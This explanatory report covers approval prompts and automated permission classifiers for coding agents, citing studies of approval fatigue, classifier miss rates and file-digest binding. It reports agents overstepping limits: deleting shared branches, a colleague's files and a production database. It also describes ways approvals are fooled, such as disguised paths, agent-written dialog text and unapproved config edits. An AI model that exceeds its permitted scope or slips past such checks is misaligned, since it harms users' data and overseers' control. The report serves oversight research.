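A sandbox blocks actions outside its limits, but an agent can still do harm inside them, for example by deleting the wrong branch of a project it is supposed to edit. Approval prompts are meant to catch such actions, whether the user answers them or a second model does, as in Claude Code's auto mode.

### What an approval can catch

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might propose a dangerous action. It may go further than the user wanted, misjudge what an action will affect, follow planted instructions, or pursue a goal of its own. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on the laptop. The command contained nothing malicious, so only someone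 who knew what the user meant could tell it was wrong.

An approval works only if the user sees the real action, understands it and has time to judge it, and if the approved action is the one that runs. Each condition can fail. A prompt for `npm install` does not show the install scripts, and in the GhostApproval flaw a disguised file path redirected an approved edit. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) cites Weng's observation that the agent itself writes the description in the approval dialog. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) approved a request expecting one thing, and the agent did another.

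### How developers answer the prompts

Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gives a figure of 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. This suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command, though they may also reject a plan because they prefer another design.

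Independent surveys suggest that people review permission requests inconsistently. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they looked more closely at riskier requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

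Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant.

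Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show that awareness makes people careless, but it gives companies little reason to expect warnings alone to fix the problem. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and people may not notice how little they read.

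### Do people notice a dangerous command?

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier, the model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused.

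The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated requests. But fatigue explains only part of the result, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most employees do, because they knew they were in a study and their own files were not at risk. Anthropic also published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison.

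People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

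That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, but the conditions were easier. The prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. The actions were also milder, and some participants may have welcomed the extra help. Together, the studies suggest that the catch rate of human review varies and may depend heavily on the wording and number of prompts.

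### Modes that skip the questions

Many developers avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts. Some of the sessions on the Mac that Elastic investigated also used this mode.

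Auto mode is meant to replace this habit. Claude Code still lets the agent read files and edit the project without a check, but it sends shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files, so neither the agent's arguments nor planted text can influence it directly.

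In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier makes a quick first pass that errs towards blocking, then a slower second pass that rechecks whatever the first one flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. When auto mode starts, Claude Code also suspends allow rules broad enough to let commands skip the classifier.

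### How often automatic reviewers are wrong

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. Anthropic has published several measurements of these rates.

| What Anthropic tested | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions from its employees' sessions, March | 10,000 | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request, March | 52 | 17% missed |
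| Artificial attempts to send data out, March | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Dangerous commands from the tester study, August | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, August | Not stated | 12% missed before improvements, 7% after |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for an agent's own mistakes, but with only 52 cases the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. It also reflects the choice to add a second pass, which reduced false blocks but increased misses. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of these actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. The fall from 12% to 7% includes attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic, although the classifier also improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

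Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is hard to interpret because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

Independent tests produced much higher error rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 benchmark tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches. Each request is deliberately vague about its limits. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's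 and the reviewer approved.

The team then added one sentence to each request to state the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Falsely blocked, original request | Falsely blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 8% | 37% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
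| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2% |

The products are not directly comparable because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, and Claude Code's agent proposed only 24 that were out of bounds. The effect of the extra sentence is clearer. For 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions, neither the request nor anything else the agent had read contained the rule it broke, so a reviewer could only guess whether they were allowed. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-bounds actions in 384 runs.

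Real users may not write limits as complete as those Yang and colleagues used, which came from the answer key. Still, a company could put stable rules, such as "delete only files you created", in its standing instructions. Using a stronger reviewing model did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. It reduced them for Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to answer, which Claude Code treats as a block.

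### What the rates mean for 1,000 actions

The table applies the measured error rates to a hypothetical case in which an agent proposes 1,000 actions that need approval and ten of them are harmful.

| Reviewer and source of the rate | Harmful actions that pass, of 10 | Harmless actions stopped, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Person, Anthropic's tester study | 8.6 | Not measured |
| Person, Yan's study | 4.0 | 58 |
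| Claude Code's classifier, Anthropic's March tests | 1.7 | 4 |
| Claude Code's classifier, vague requests | 5.4 | About 360 |
| Claude Code's classifier, limits stated | 0.8 | 20 |

A tester who had already seen 50 prompts would let through 9.5 of the ten harmful actions. The classifier does better in most rows, but with vague requests it would let through more harmful actions than the people in Yan's study did. The figure of 360 stopped actions is pessimistic for everyday work, because that benchmark consists of deletions, restarts and similar changes whose limits are unclear.

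If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, the figures in the middle column would fall to a tenth, while those in the right column would hardly change. The table also counts every harmful action equally. A company might prefer a reviewer that allows two mistaken branch deletions to one that allows the deletion of one production database.

### When the approved file stays the same

A careful approval can also fail if other files change afterward. Suppose a reviewer approves `deploy.yml`, which tells the release system to run Terraform, a program that creates cloud resources. The file contains little more than that command, and other files list the resources and the access they receive. If someone edits one of those files before the command runs, the approval still looks valid because `deploy.yml` has not changed.

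Hossen examined the history of 20 public projects that work this way. Of 5,251 commits, 542 changed a file that the approved run would read, and 296 of those (54.6%) did not change the approved file. These were ordinary changes, not attacks. One project accounted for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%.

The October 2026 proposal ties an approval to the contents of every project file that the run is configured to read. At approval, the system computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any of those files changes. It computes the digest again before the run and refuses to continue if the two differ. In one demonstration, Hossen edited a settings file to reduce the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. The new check rejected the edit, which a check of the approved file alone accepted.

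Under the proposal, the system would have to request a standing approval again after 542 of the 5,251 commits, about one in ten. That is more than twice the 246 new requests that checking only the approved file would trigger. Tying the approval to a snapshot of the whole project is simpler and safe for a single run, but any later commit would end the approval.

The harder problem is listing the right files. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to do this in 62 runs, and their lists included all the necessary files in 59. But in 16 runs on the same Terraform project, the agents produced five different lists, and in two of them the list left out every Terraform file. Hossen recommends taking the list from a source that the system can check, such as Terraform's record of its inputs, and using the agent's list only as a suggestion. The method doesn't cover anything outside the project, such as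 packages that the run downloads.

### Human approval or firm limits

The test with vague requests is an argument for having a person approve consequential actions, because the user often knows something that no reviewer can find in the request, such as which files belong to a colleague. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also advised using it in isolated environments. Developers seem to agree, since 65% of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

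The opposing view is that frequent approval prompts give false comfort and that fixed limits should replace most of them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, but gives no sample size or period. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes the same argument, that safety should rest on fixed limits on files, networks and programs rather than on prompts or the model's judgement alone. An automatic reviewer is also a model and can misjudge an action, so it does not count as a fixed limit.

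Both sides would keep some approval prompts, but they disagree about whether people would read the remaining ones properly, and the evidence is mixed. Testers paid more attention early in a session, but still not much. In another part of Yan's study, a model handled the actions it considered safe and passed ten of the 18 to the user, including all seven that went too far. Users blocked those seven 53.9% of the time, no more often than people who had to answer all 18 prompts. However, ten prompts in a few minutes is still frequent, and nobody seems to have tested developers who see only one or two a day.

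Letting users write their own limits does not easily solve the problem. A third group in Yan's study could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and blocked only 39.6% of the actions that went too far. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found none that combined little effort for the user, formally defined rules and enforcement that does not depend on a model. The five commercial agents it examined often made users choose between frequent prompts and a model reviewer they could barely inspect or control.

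Human approval is best suited to actions that are rare, hard to undo and easy to describe, such as the deletion of PocketOS's production database and its backups. The hosting provider could have asked a person to confirm the deletion, whichever program had requested it. The confirmation would have had to go through a channel the agent could not use, such as a message to the person's phone. Otherwise, the agent might have approved its own request.
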